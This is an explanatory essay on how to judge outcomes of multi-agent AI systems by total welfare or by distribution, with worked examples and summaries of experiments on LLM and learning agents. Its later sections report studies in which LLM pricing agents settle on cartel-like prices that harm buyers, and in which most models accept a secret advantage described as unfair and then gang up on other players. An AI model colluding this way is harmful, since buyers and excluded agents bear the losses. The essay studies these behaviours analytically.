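Economists have argued about the human version of this problem since at least 1932, when Lionel Robbins attacked comparisons of different people's satisfaction. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make such comparisons constantly, such as when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. They often get them wrong, particularly for people from very different backgrounds, but that doesn't make the comparisons meaningless. He adds that utilitarians only need to compare gains and losses, not know who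 is better off overall.

This reply works well when payoffs stand for money, time or harm to people, and less well when they are points a programmer made up. Even then, some conclusions don't require comparing payoffs between players. In the public goods game, every player does worse when all withhold than when all contribute, whatever scale each player uses.

Another weakness of the price of anarchy is that, as a ratio, it depends on where zero is set. If every player in the four-person public goods game received 10 extra units whatever anyone did, the incentives would be the same, but the price of anarchy would fall from 8 ÷ 4 = 2 to 48 ÷ 44, or about 1.1. Welfare efficiency at the equilibrium would still be 0. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) proposes measuring each agent's gain over its outside option, such as not travelling.

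The 5/2 guarantee has the same weakness. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a shared machine with a delay of 2x − 1 seconds for x tasks. The delay is positive whenever there is at least one task, but the formula gives −1 for an empty machine, and the classical proof excludes such formulas. Allowing them removes any upper limit on the price of anarchy, even with two agents. Welfare efficiency avoids these problems but depends on the worst possible total, so adding one catastrophic option to a game makes every other outcome look nearly perfect.

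### A high total with empty districts

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, used a total of this kind to judge where AI agents chose to live. They placed 225 agents at random in nine city blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's payoff peaked at 1 in a half-full block and fell more steeply in emptier blocks than in fuller ones, so agents had a reason to leave a thinly populated block for a crowded one. They instructed the agents to consider both their own payoff and the group's.

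Li and colleagues divided the final total welfare by the best possible total and called the result the price of anarchy, so in their study 1 is the best score. Groups running OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini settled at about 0.86. Groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro or either of two DeepSeek models reached 1, with 25 agents in every block. More than half of Gemini's moves raised the group's total without benefiting the agent that moved. A public message board raised o1-mini's score to 0.93 but barely changed o3-mini's.

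Under the payoff formula, a group can score about 0.86 even with two blocks empty, because every agent gets that much if they spread evenly over the other seven. Nobody will move back, since the first resident of an empty block would get 0.04. With one empty block the score is 0.94. Li and colleagues recognised that the total might be high even when some blocks were nearly deserted, so they added a Gini coefficient for the number of residents per block. The o1-mini and o3-mini groups had a coefficient of about 0.22, roughly what two empty blocks would produce.

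This coefficient does not measure inequality between agents. With two empty blocks and seven equally full ones, all 225 agents have the same payoff. The empty blocks are a further problem only if they are bad for someone the payoffs leave out, such as shopkeepers or the taxpayers who maintain the streets. A utilitarian would add those losses to the sum, which is right in principle, but evaluators often don't know what they have left out, and a second measure is an easy way to find out.

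### Who gets what

A more basic objection is that very different distributions can have the same total, as the two loading-dock schedules do. A utilitarian who takes those payoffs at face value has no reason to prefer the rotation.

Utilitarians usually reply that such payoffs don't measure welfare. An extra unit of income typically does more for a firm near bankruptcy than for a comfortable one, so rotation would give the higher total once the payoffs were adjusted for this. The same reasoning explains why utilitarians often support redistributing money, but it doesn't apply when the payoffs already measure wellbeing.

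Harsanyi's argument was supposed to cover that case too, but it has a gap here. As Greaves (2016) recounts in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi adds up utilities in a technical sense, which describe how good various gambles are for a person and need not be amounts of wellbeing. Suppose that utility is the square root of wellbeing. Two people with 5 units of wellbeing each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while a pair with 10 and 0 has only about 3.2, although total wellbeing is the same. For the loading dock, total utility is then 8 under the rotation and about 7.7 under the unequal schedule.

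Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede Sen's point that Harsanyi's theorem leads to a sum of wellbeing only with a further assumption. One must assume that if a person faces an even chance of doubling their wellbeing or losing all of it, this is just as good for them as keeping what they have. Few people would take that bet. One defence, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk attribute to Greaves and others, is that wellbeing may have no natural unit, in which case one can choose units that make the assumption true.

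Without that move, Harsanyi's reasoning still supports adding up people's wellbeing, but with extra weight given to gains for the worse off. How much extra depends on how cautious a person should be when taking risks with their own wellbeing. Someone who would choose a guaranteed 4 over a gamble with a three-in-four chance of a daytime slot and a one-in-four chance of the 3 a.m. slot should also prefer the rotation.

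## The case for judging by how gains are shared

People who judge outcomes by distribution prefer the loading-dock rotation, which gives every firm 4, to the schedule of 5, 5, 5 and 1 with the same total. They do so even if the payoffs already measure wellbeing perfectly. Their main reason is that nobody receives the total. What the three daytime firms gain does nothing for the fourth unless they hand some of it over. (If each of them paid the fourth firm 1, the unequal schedule would be exactly as good as the rotation, so the comparison should come after any such payments.)

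This case is easy because equality does not reduce the total gain. Views about how to share gains differ on how much of the total to give up for a better distribution, and on whether equality is what matters.

### Equality, priority and the worst off

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some to be worse off than others, at least when they have done nothing to deserve it. Suppose four agents could end up with payoffs of 1, 1, 1 and 5, or with 1 each. Egalitarianism implies that the second outcome is better in one respect, because it is more equal, even though it is better for nobody. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so they can still think the second outcome worse overall.

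Parfit also described an alternative, the priority view, on which a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well anyone else is doing. On this view, cutting the richest agent from 5 to 1 is only a loss. Moving a unit from that agent to one of the others is an improvement, and can still be one if part of the unit is lost in the transfer. People who hold the priority view can disagree widely about how large that part may be.

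In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Like Harsanyi, he imagined people choosing the rules without knowing their own position. But Rawls thought they would have no basis for treating every position as equally likely and would protect themselves against the worst one, since they might have to live in it permanently.

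Harsanyi objected that, under Rawls's principle, a tiny gain for the worst-off person would outweigh any loss to everyone else. Rawls answered that he meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale choices, so citing him in support of a particular dock schedule is a stretch. The principle fits better where many people depend on the same rules for their livelihood, as they might on a marketplace run by AI agents.

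Two economists expressed such views mathematically. Anthony Atkinson argued in 1970 that every measure of inequality contains a judgement about how much equality is worth, and that researchers should state theirs openly. Amartya Sen proposed in 1976 to weight people's incomes by their rank, so that the poorest person's income counts most. Sen also asked what should be equal, since two people with the same income are not equally well off if one has to spend half of it on treatment for a disability.

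### Five measures and one example

The Gini coefficient adds up the payoff gaps between all pairs of agents and compares the result with the average payoff. For n agents with payoffs x₁ to xₙ and an average of m,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²m).

With payoffs of 1, 1, 1 and 5, three of the six pairs differ by 4 and the other three are equal. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it equals 24. The average is 2, and the Gini coefficient is 24 ÷ (2 × 16 × 2) = 0.375.

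If one agent holds everything, the coefficient is (n − 1)/n, which is only 0.75 for four agents and 0.5 for two. Some researchers therefore multiply it by n/(n − 1), which turns 0.375 into 0.5 for four agents. The two versions differ most in small groups, so comparing those figures across studies requires knowing which version each study uses.

The value judgement in the Gini coefficient is that only shares matter. Doubling every payoff leaves it unchanged, and so does halving every payoff.

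The Atkinson index requires the evaluator to choose a number ε, which sets how strongly they object to inequality. It starts from the equal payoff e that would be exactly as good as the actual outcome:

e = ((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)), and A = 1 − e/m.

When ε is 1, e is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the payoffs. An extra unit for an agent with payoff x gets a weight of 1/x^ε, so it counts five times as much for an agent that has 1 as for an agent that has 5 when ε is 1, and 25 times as much when ε is 2. For the four agents, e is about 1.5 when ε is 1, which gives an index of about 0.25, and 1.25 when ε is 2, which gives an index of 0.375. An index of 0.25 means the group could lose a quarter of its total without any loss in value if it shared the rest equally.

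Judging an outcome by its minimum payoff, here 1, is the simplest way to put the worst off first. It implies that no gain to better-off agents can make up for even the smallest loss to the worst-off one.

Nash welfare is the product of the payoffs, here 5. Equal percentage gains count equally, so doubling a payoff of 1 is as good as doubling a payoff of 5. Unlike the sum, the product ranks outcomes the same way whether a developer scores an agent from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. But it is 0 whenever any agent has 0, even if all the others have high payoffs.

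Sen's measure is the average payoff multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, here 2 × 0.625 = 1.25. More intuitively, it is the average of the lower payoff when two agents are picked at random and the same agent can be picked twice. Both picks land on the richest agent once in 16 times, so the average is (15 × 1 + 1 × 5) ÷ 16 = 1.25. Ranked from poorest to richest, the four agents get weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 16. This weighting reflects a judgement that how much an agent's gains count depends on its place in the ranking, not on its distance from the next agent.

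| Payoffs | Total | Gini | Atkinson (ε = 1) | Minimum | Product | Sen's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 each | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index measure only inequality, so they give the last two rows the same score, although everyone is better off with 1.4. The other measures rank outcomes as a whole, but they handle the trade-off differently. The total and the product rank 1, 1, 1 and 5 above 1.4 each, while the minimum and Sen's measure rank 1.4 each higher. Atkinson's e ranks 1.4 each higher only when ε exceeds about 1.3.

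### Equal and badly off

A low Gini coefficient is consistent with almost any level of welfare, and games between AI agents produce examples. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 12,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each between two agents that used the same model. In each round, each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received no penalty and its partner received a penalty of 10.

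To compare the pairs, Han and colleagues rescaled the penalties so that no penalty scores 1 and the largest scores 0. Two agents that always cooperate average 0.8 each, two that always defect average 0.4 each, and two that take turns exploiting each other average 0.5 each. In all three cases, both agents in the pair have the same average. Scores differ only when one agent exploits its partner more often than it is exploited, and the gap equals the difference between the two rates. In the experiment, equality was high among pairs with very low joint welfare, lower among pairs in the middle, and higher again among the most successful pairs.

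Han and colleagues conclude that inequality in such a game measures one-sided exploitation and should not be read as evidence about whether models prefer fairness. Their main experiment supports this. They multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged, yet Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the factor. Across all the pairs, inequality showed no trend with the factor, so anyone monitoring only equality would have missed the change in behaviour.

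Agents can share their gains almost equally while ruining a common resource. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents to play Harvest, a game in which apples regrow only where other apples are still nearby. Purely selfish agents stripped the orchard of apples and scored 0.99 for equality, where 1 is perfect. The most successful pair scored 0.96 and collected almost 50% more. Each method had only one training run, so the small difference in equality means little, but the difference in the harvest is substantial.

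Deaths can make a group look more equal. Suppose two of five agents starve and the other three end up with 4 each. The Gini coefficient is 0 for the survivors alone and 0.4 for all five if the dead count as having 0. In Rehm's fishery, where agents that could not feed themselves dropped out permanently, the two methods would give quite different results for the same run. The safest rule is to fix the list of members at the start and keep everyone on it.

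### Equal pay for unequal work

Wei and colleagues also used a game called Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent would rather pick apples while the other cleans. They used the same formula to measure how equally the agents shared both the rewards and the time spent cleaning.

The two scores can differ widely. Agents trained to dislike unequal rewards averaged 0.60 for equality of rewards but only 0.22 for equality of labour. These averages correspond to one of the two agents taking 70% of the rewards and one doing 89% of the cleaning. In seven of ten runs, only one agent cleaned regularly. Wei and colleagues explain that this training mostly led the free rider to leave some apples for its partner and did little to make it clean.

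Their own method did better on both scores. It rewarded each agent according to a weighted average of its own and its partner's returns, with a penalty for inequality that has the same mathematical form as Atkinson's e. These agents scored 0.77 for equality of rewards and 0.74 for equality of labour, and collected 0.31 apples per step. Agents trained to maximise the pair's average reward collected 0.18, and in every run one of them did all the cleaning. So training for equality can raise the total, although this result comes from two small neural networks in a version of the game where half the attempts at cleaning failed.

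Unequal work is not always unfair. If one agent is much better at cleaning, it makes sense for that agent to do most of the cleaning, and the pair can share the apples. It also matters whether the work burdens anyone. A program does not obviously suffer from cleaning a simulated river, but a company whose agent does all the checking for a shared project may pay for all the computing time. When work does burden someone, it is better to subtract that burden from their payoff before measuring inequality than to aim for equal hours.

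### Where zero lies

Like the price of anarchy, the Gini coefficient, the Atkinson index and the product depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. If each of the four agents receives 10 extra units, the gaps between them stay the same, but the Gini coefficient falls from 0.375 to 0.06. The minimum and Sen's measure avoid this problem, because adding the same amount to every payoff raises each measure by that amount and leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged. Negative payoffs cause worse problems. For payoffs of −1, −1, −1 and 5, the Gini formula gives 2.25, far above its supposed maximum, and if the payoffs add up to zero, it is undefined. The product ranks two agents with −3 each above two agents with 2 each, because the first pair's product is 9 and the second's is 4.

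Negative payoffs are a practical problem for the Gini coefficient because simulations often include fines. In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent can give up 1 point to take 50 from another. Cleanup agents did this so often early in training that their returns were negative, and Wei and colleagues had to treat gains and losses separately in their agents' reward formula. Han and colleagues avoided negative numbers by rescaling the penalties, but the Gini coefficient then depends on where the rescaling puts zero. One solution is again to measure each agent's gain over its outside option. A negative payoff then means that the agent would have been better off not taking part, and an evaluator should report such cases separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

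### Inequality of attention

The Gini coefficient can measure how unequally anything is distributed, including things that aren't a measure of anyone's welfare. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked populations of LLM agents to recommend songs, following a 2006 experiment with human listeners. Each agent saw 48 unfamiliar titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some populations saw no information about earlier choices. In others, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had already received, with the songs listed either in random order or with the most popular at the top.

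Across 13 models, the Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of recommendations averaged 0.446 without the counts, 0.706 with them, and 0.794 when popular songs also came first. But songs have no welfare, and an unequal distribution could mean that most agents found the best songs. Even without the counts, the agents clearly favoured some songs over others.

Other results in the experiment are better grounds for concern. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among agents that saw no counts did. Separate runs with the same songs and model also produced different hits. As Hashemi and colleagues point out, two runs can have similar inequality even if entirely different songs win. The Gini coefficient ignores who holds which share. That is appropriate when comparing people whose claims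 are equal, but it means the coefficient can't show whether the right songs won.

Using this to judge distribution requires specifying who gains or loses. For musicians paid per recommendation, the coefficient would provide some evidence about their incomes. For listeners, it matters more whether they like what the agents recommend.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to train an AI system directly on a measure of distribution. In its simulated economy, agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Agents differ in skill, so some earn more per house than others. An AI planner sets income tax rates, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learn by trial and error how to do well under the taxes, while the planner learns which taxes produce the results it is rewarded for.

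A revised version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes economies of four or ten agents. Each run covers ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate between 0% and 100% for each of seven income brackets. The planner can observe the agents' incomes and trades but not their skill. To keep learning stable, the researchers first trained the agents without taxes, then introduced taxes gradually.

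They gave the planner one of two objectives. The first was equality times productivity,

(1 − n/(n − 1) × G) × total coins.

The second objective was a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with larger weights for agents with lower incomes. An agent's utility rose with its coins, though each extra coin added less, and fell with the work it did. Zheng and colleagues call this objective "utilitarian", but the weights make it closer to the priority view.

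The planner competed with three alternatives: no taxes, a simplified version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. The economy without taxes always had the highest production and the lowest equality. In the 2020 version, the AI planner scored 16% higher than the Saez tax on the trade-off between equality and productivity. In the revised version, its advantages were:

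| Objective | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted utility | 8% | 2% |

The ranking of the existing taxes depended on the objective. The Saez tax always beat the US tax on weighted utility, but the US tax often won on equality times productivity, particularly with ten agents. It did so even though the researchers tuned the Saez tax for each objective. A claim that one tax is better for society than another is therefore incomplete without the measure used to compare them.

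Part of the AI planner's advantage came from effects that the Saez formula leaves out. When the planner raised the tax on a high bracket, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so poorer agents earned less even though they didn't pay the tax. Agents also learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. In a trial with people earning real money, the 2020 planner's taxes matched the Saez tax on equality and productivity and did better on weighted utility.

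The product of equality and productivity has a flaw that the plain version of Sen's measure does not. Because Zheng and colleagues rescaled the Gini coefficient to have a maximum of 1, any coins the richest agent has beyond what the second-richest has add nothing to the score. Payoffs of 1, 1, 1 and 5 score 0.5 × 8 = 4, and payoffs of 1 each score 1 × 4 = 4. Destroying the richest agent's extra 4 coins would therefore leave the planner's score unchanged. The planner still has a reason to let that agent earn them, because it can tax them and share the revenue. But an objective that doesn't penalize levelling down is risky for a system with more drastic options than taxation. The product also measures equality only in coins, so an agent that works twice as hard as another for the same income counts as equally well off.

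### Language models as allocators

Later work has tested LLMs in a similar role. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 20 of them to distribute questions among 12 smaller models of very different ability. Each question stood for a job, and the more jobs a recipient got, the better off it counted as being. The score was

(1 − Gini coefficient of jobs received) × (correct answers ÷ cost of answering).

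Giving most of the work to the best recipients raises efficiency but lowers equality. Shi and colleagues report that most LLMs tended to do this, and that the best chatbots were often poor allocators. GPT-5 with high reasoning ranked last. Requiring shorter explanations made the allocations less equal, while promising rewards for fairness or threatening penalties for inequality made them more equal, usually with some loss of efficiency. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

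Simple rules provide a more informative comparison. Assigning jobs at random scored 27.6, which beat 15 of the 20 models. A rule that always chose the recipient with the fewest jobs scored 36.5, and one that chose among the most cost-effective recipients scored 31.2, both of which beat every LLM. The LLMs may have done worse partly because they saw only the last three turns of the history, which makes it harder to even out the jobs.

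Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by efficiency so that no allocator could score well by sacrificing either one entirely. But the rule that pursued only efficiency still outscored every LLM, despite having the lowest fairness score in the comparison (0.25), because it was about three times as efficient as the even-handed rule. Almost opposite policies can therefore earn similar scores. The product is also not a version of Sen's measure, because its two factors describe different things, the spread of jobs and the return on spending.

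It is also unclear whether anyone's welfare was at stake, since the recipients were language models answering quiz questions and presumably none was worse off for getting fewer questions. If an agent instead allocates work among freelancers, the number of jobs each receives is a reasonable stand-in for income, and a very uneven allocation could leave some unable to pay the rent.

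## Whose welfare counts: the agents, the people they act for, or everyone affected

Every standard so far requires choosing whose results to measure, and simulations usually measure only the agents' results. That choice can determine whether an outcome is judged good, because agents on one side of a market can cooperate, divide the gains equally and keep this up for years while leaving people on the other side worse off. Collusion here means behaviour by which sellers or other rivals keep prices or gains above the competitive level at others' expense.

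### A price that suits every seller

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs 20 per unit to make, and buyers want 100 − P units in total at a price of P. If the sellers compete until the price falls to the cost of 20, buyers take 80 units. Some of those units are worth almost 100 to their buyers and others barely 20. The buyers' surplus, which is the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200. The sellers make no profit.

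At a price of 60, the sellers earn 40 on each of 40 units, for a total of 1,600, the most they can get. Buyers keep ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. The remaining 800 is lost because the sellers no longer make 40 units that were worth more to buyers than they cost to make.

| Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 200 |
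| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,800 |

If only the sellers' welfare counts, the move from a price of 20 to 60 is an improvement. Each seller's profit rises from 0 to 800, so the total, the minimum and the product of their profits all increase. The split is equal, welfare efficiency reaches 1, and both firms are less likely to go bankrupt. The higher price can also last, because a seller that cut its price to 59 would earn 1,599 instead of 800 for one period but lose all later profit if its rival then returned to 20 permanently.

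If we also count the buyers, the high price becomes worse overall, because they lose 2,400 and the sellers gain only 1,600. Money may matter more to struggling shopkeepers than to their customers, but the high price would be better overall only if a unit of money were worth more than one and a half times as much to the sellers as to the buyers.

### Threats, and habits that look like threats

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed that simple learning programs could arrive at high prices without instructions or communication. The programs used Q-learning. Each kept a table of how profitable each action had been in each situation, defined by both programs' prices in the previous period, and made fewer random experiments over time. When the economists forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, the rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the high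 price. They interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment, the classic way for human cartels to hold together.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of such programs in the same market. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average was 0.67, and after a forced cut 98% of pairs returned to their earlier pattern. The researchers then switched off learning and examined the supposed threat of punishment. In 960 pairs, a forced price increase provoked the same drop in the rival's price as a forced cut did, although a punishment meant to keep prices up should not follow an increase. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same pattern, so these pairs would have returned to it after any disturbance.

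The threat was also weak. The one-period price cut from the 2020 test lost money in 92% of pairs, but the most profitable deviation would have raised the deviator's profit by 17.5% on average. The high prices lasted because neither program tried it. In all but one of the pairs, at least one seller could have gained by changing its strategy alone. These patterns therefore recover from a disturbance without being Nash equilibria, whereas an even split of drivers between left and right is a Nash equilibrium that does not recover from one.

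When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The high price depended on the two programs having trained together. In the 2020 experiment, the extra profit also dropped sharply after a similar swap, but it partly recovered as the programs kept learning.

High prices can even come from a simple mistake about demand. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate how their sales depend on their own price and ignore what rivals charge. In one of their simulated markets, a seller with price p and a rival at price r sells, on average,

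2.5 − p + 0.4r.

With no production costs, the competitive price is about 1.56. Suppose the two prices happen to rise and fall together, so that r always equals p. Each seller then observes sales of 2.5 − 0.6p and concludes that customers care less about its price than they really do. The price that maximises p × (2.5 − 0.6p) is about 2.08, the same price a cartel would choose. In the simulations, the sellers' prices did not move exactly together and ended up near the competitive level, near the cartel level or in between, depending on chance.

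Sceptics can draw on the same paper, in which Wu and Zeevi prove that a seller that takes rivals' prices into account earns more than one that ignores them. Each seller therefore has a reason to switch, and once all have switched, prices converge to the competitive level. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market for identical goods. One algorithm kept prices near the ceiling when paired with itself. Without that algorithm, 20 of 21 pairings ended at competitive prices after ten million periods. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

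These are good reasons not to infer real cartels from the 2020 result, but the competitive outcome can be slow to arrive. Pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 periods to reach it, or almost 70 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites a field study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

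### Language models as sellers

LLMs can set prices without any such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market from the 2020 experiment for 300 periods. In each period, each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Neither agent was told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

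Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version added a warning against actions that undermine profitability, while the other added that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions, run 21 times each, led to prices and profits above the competitive level over the last 50 periods. The version with the warning led to substantially higher prices than the other, and the two sellers' combined profit was close to what a monopolist would have earned.

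Of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. This is good evidence that planning to avoid a price war can raise prices, but it is probably only part of the explanation, since the agents rarely mentioned one.

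The original runs are from late 2023 and early 2024, but a 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found different behavior. When the instructions stressed profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. With the other instructions, the average price was slightly below the competitive one.

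### Do differences between sellers protect buyers?

In these experiments, both sellers used the same model and the same instructions, which would make it easier for them to coordinate. Real competitors are likely to buy different software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested one difference between agents at a time, with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long horizon.

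| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

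Lee mixed models from different companies in a market with four sellers, using each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. Lee tested 11 combinations, running each one 20 times for 200 periods. The results below use a profit index, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level, and an index of buyers' surplus, which is 0 under monopoly and 1 under competition.

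| Sellers | Profit index | Runs that settled | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 19 of 20 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 of 20 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 0 of 20 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 20 of 20 | −0.01 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 of 20 | 0.94 |

The market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers would do well on every standard that counts only the sellers, but its buyers did no better than they would have under a monopoly. The market settled in every run, produced the highest profits of all 11 combinations and divided them almost equally, with the Gemini sellers at 0.88 on the profit index and the Claude sellers at 0.95.

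Low profits don't mean that buyers are doing well, either. The GPT-5 nano sellers let their prices drift to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and lost so many customers that they earned less than under competition. Buyers were slightly worse off than under a monopoly, though the sellers' profit index of −0.15 could also have come from a fierce price war. The same profit can come from a low price or a high one. In the first table, the sellers earn 1,200 at a price of either 40 or 80, but buyers get 1,800 at 40 and only 200 at 80.

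Diversity did not reliably protect buyers. The profit index averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the unmixed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Having several sellers does not reliably protect buyers either. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, four patient agents raised prices by only 11%, but Lee's four Claude sellers charged over 40% more than the competitive price.

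How a company sets up a model can matter as much as the model itself. Bichler and colleagues found that LLM agents that chose a single price every period, using a full record of past prices, could keep prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that worked from summaries of their results, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods, moved their prices towards the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves.

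### Is anyone enforcing the high price?

Many economists use the term "collusion" only if sellers would punish a rival that undercuts them. Tran and Yu (2026) tested for this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, usually by 10%. They then checked whether the rival reacted more strongly than an ordinary profit-seeker would, and whether the cut was profitable.

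Of the nine LLM pricing agents tested without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just 2 of 8 sessions. Most of the other high prices came from crude rules of thumb. Multiplying all amounts of money by ten, which should make no difference, often moved prices to a different point between the competitive and monopoly levels.

The researchers also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high. When two copies of this model faced each other, neither reacted to a 10% price cut, so a cut would have been profitable. Against a rival that often undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable between two copies. In both cases, a pair that kept its prices high earned about 1.5 times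 the competitive profit, so profits alone could not show whether the models were enforcing the price.

Keppo and colleagues argue that this distinction matters little for welfare, because high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. Tran and Yu reply in effect that the remedy depends on the process, which is a separate question. In the worked example, buyers lose 2,400 per period at a price of 60 whether or not anyone would punish a price cut. But the price may fall as soon as one seller experiments with a cut, unless others punish it and that seller learns to stop experimenting.

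### Bans, penalties and new competitors

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of governing a market, with 90 runs of each. Two LLM-run firms sold several products and could collude by dividing the products between them. With no rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions did not reliably improve on this. A public set of rules, with a program that monitored the market and imposed penalties, reduced severe collusion to 5.6% of runs.

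Garra's results with two sellers are similar, though with only seven runs per condition. With the instructions that favour high prices, the price index was 0.57 without regulation and 0.24 when the agents read a warning that someone was monitoring the market. It fell to 0.08 when Garra deducted expected damages from each seller's profit:

reported profit = actual profit − (chance of detection × accumulated overcharge).

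The agents did not know this formula and saw only that high prices earned them less than before. Adding a third seller that priced randomly around the old competitive level lowered the index to −0.37, which means prices fell below the competitive level for the new market.

Penalties that change what is profitable therefore seem to work better than instructions, but Garra could calculate the overcharge from the exact competitive price, which the simulation's demand formula provides. A real authority would have to estimate that price, and a penalty based on too low an estimate would punish sellers for covering their costs.

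### Alliances against other agents

Cooperation between agents can also harm other agents. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in two games a secret advantage that they could share with one partner. They told the agents that this was unfair to the other players, and there was no penalty for refusing. Ten of the 12 models in the main comparison accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two always refused this offer, but often accepted the same advantage when the description left out the unfairness. In the games that followed, the allies worked together against the other players, and rewards became less equal.

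It is more worrying when an agent accepts an offer after an explicit warning than when it accepts a neutrally worded one. With neutral wording, the agent may have missed the harm, although others lose just as much. The two allies entered the arrangement voluntarily and profited from it, so a measure that covered only them would record successful cooperation.

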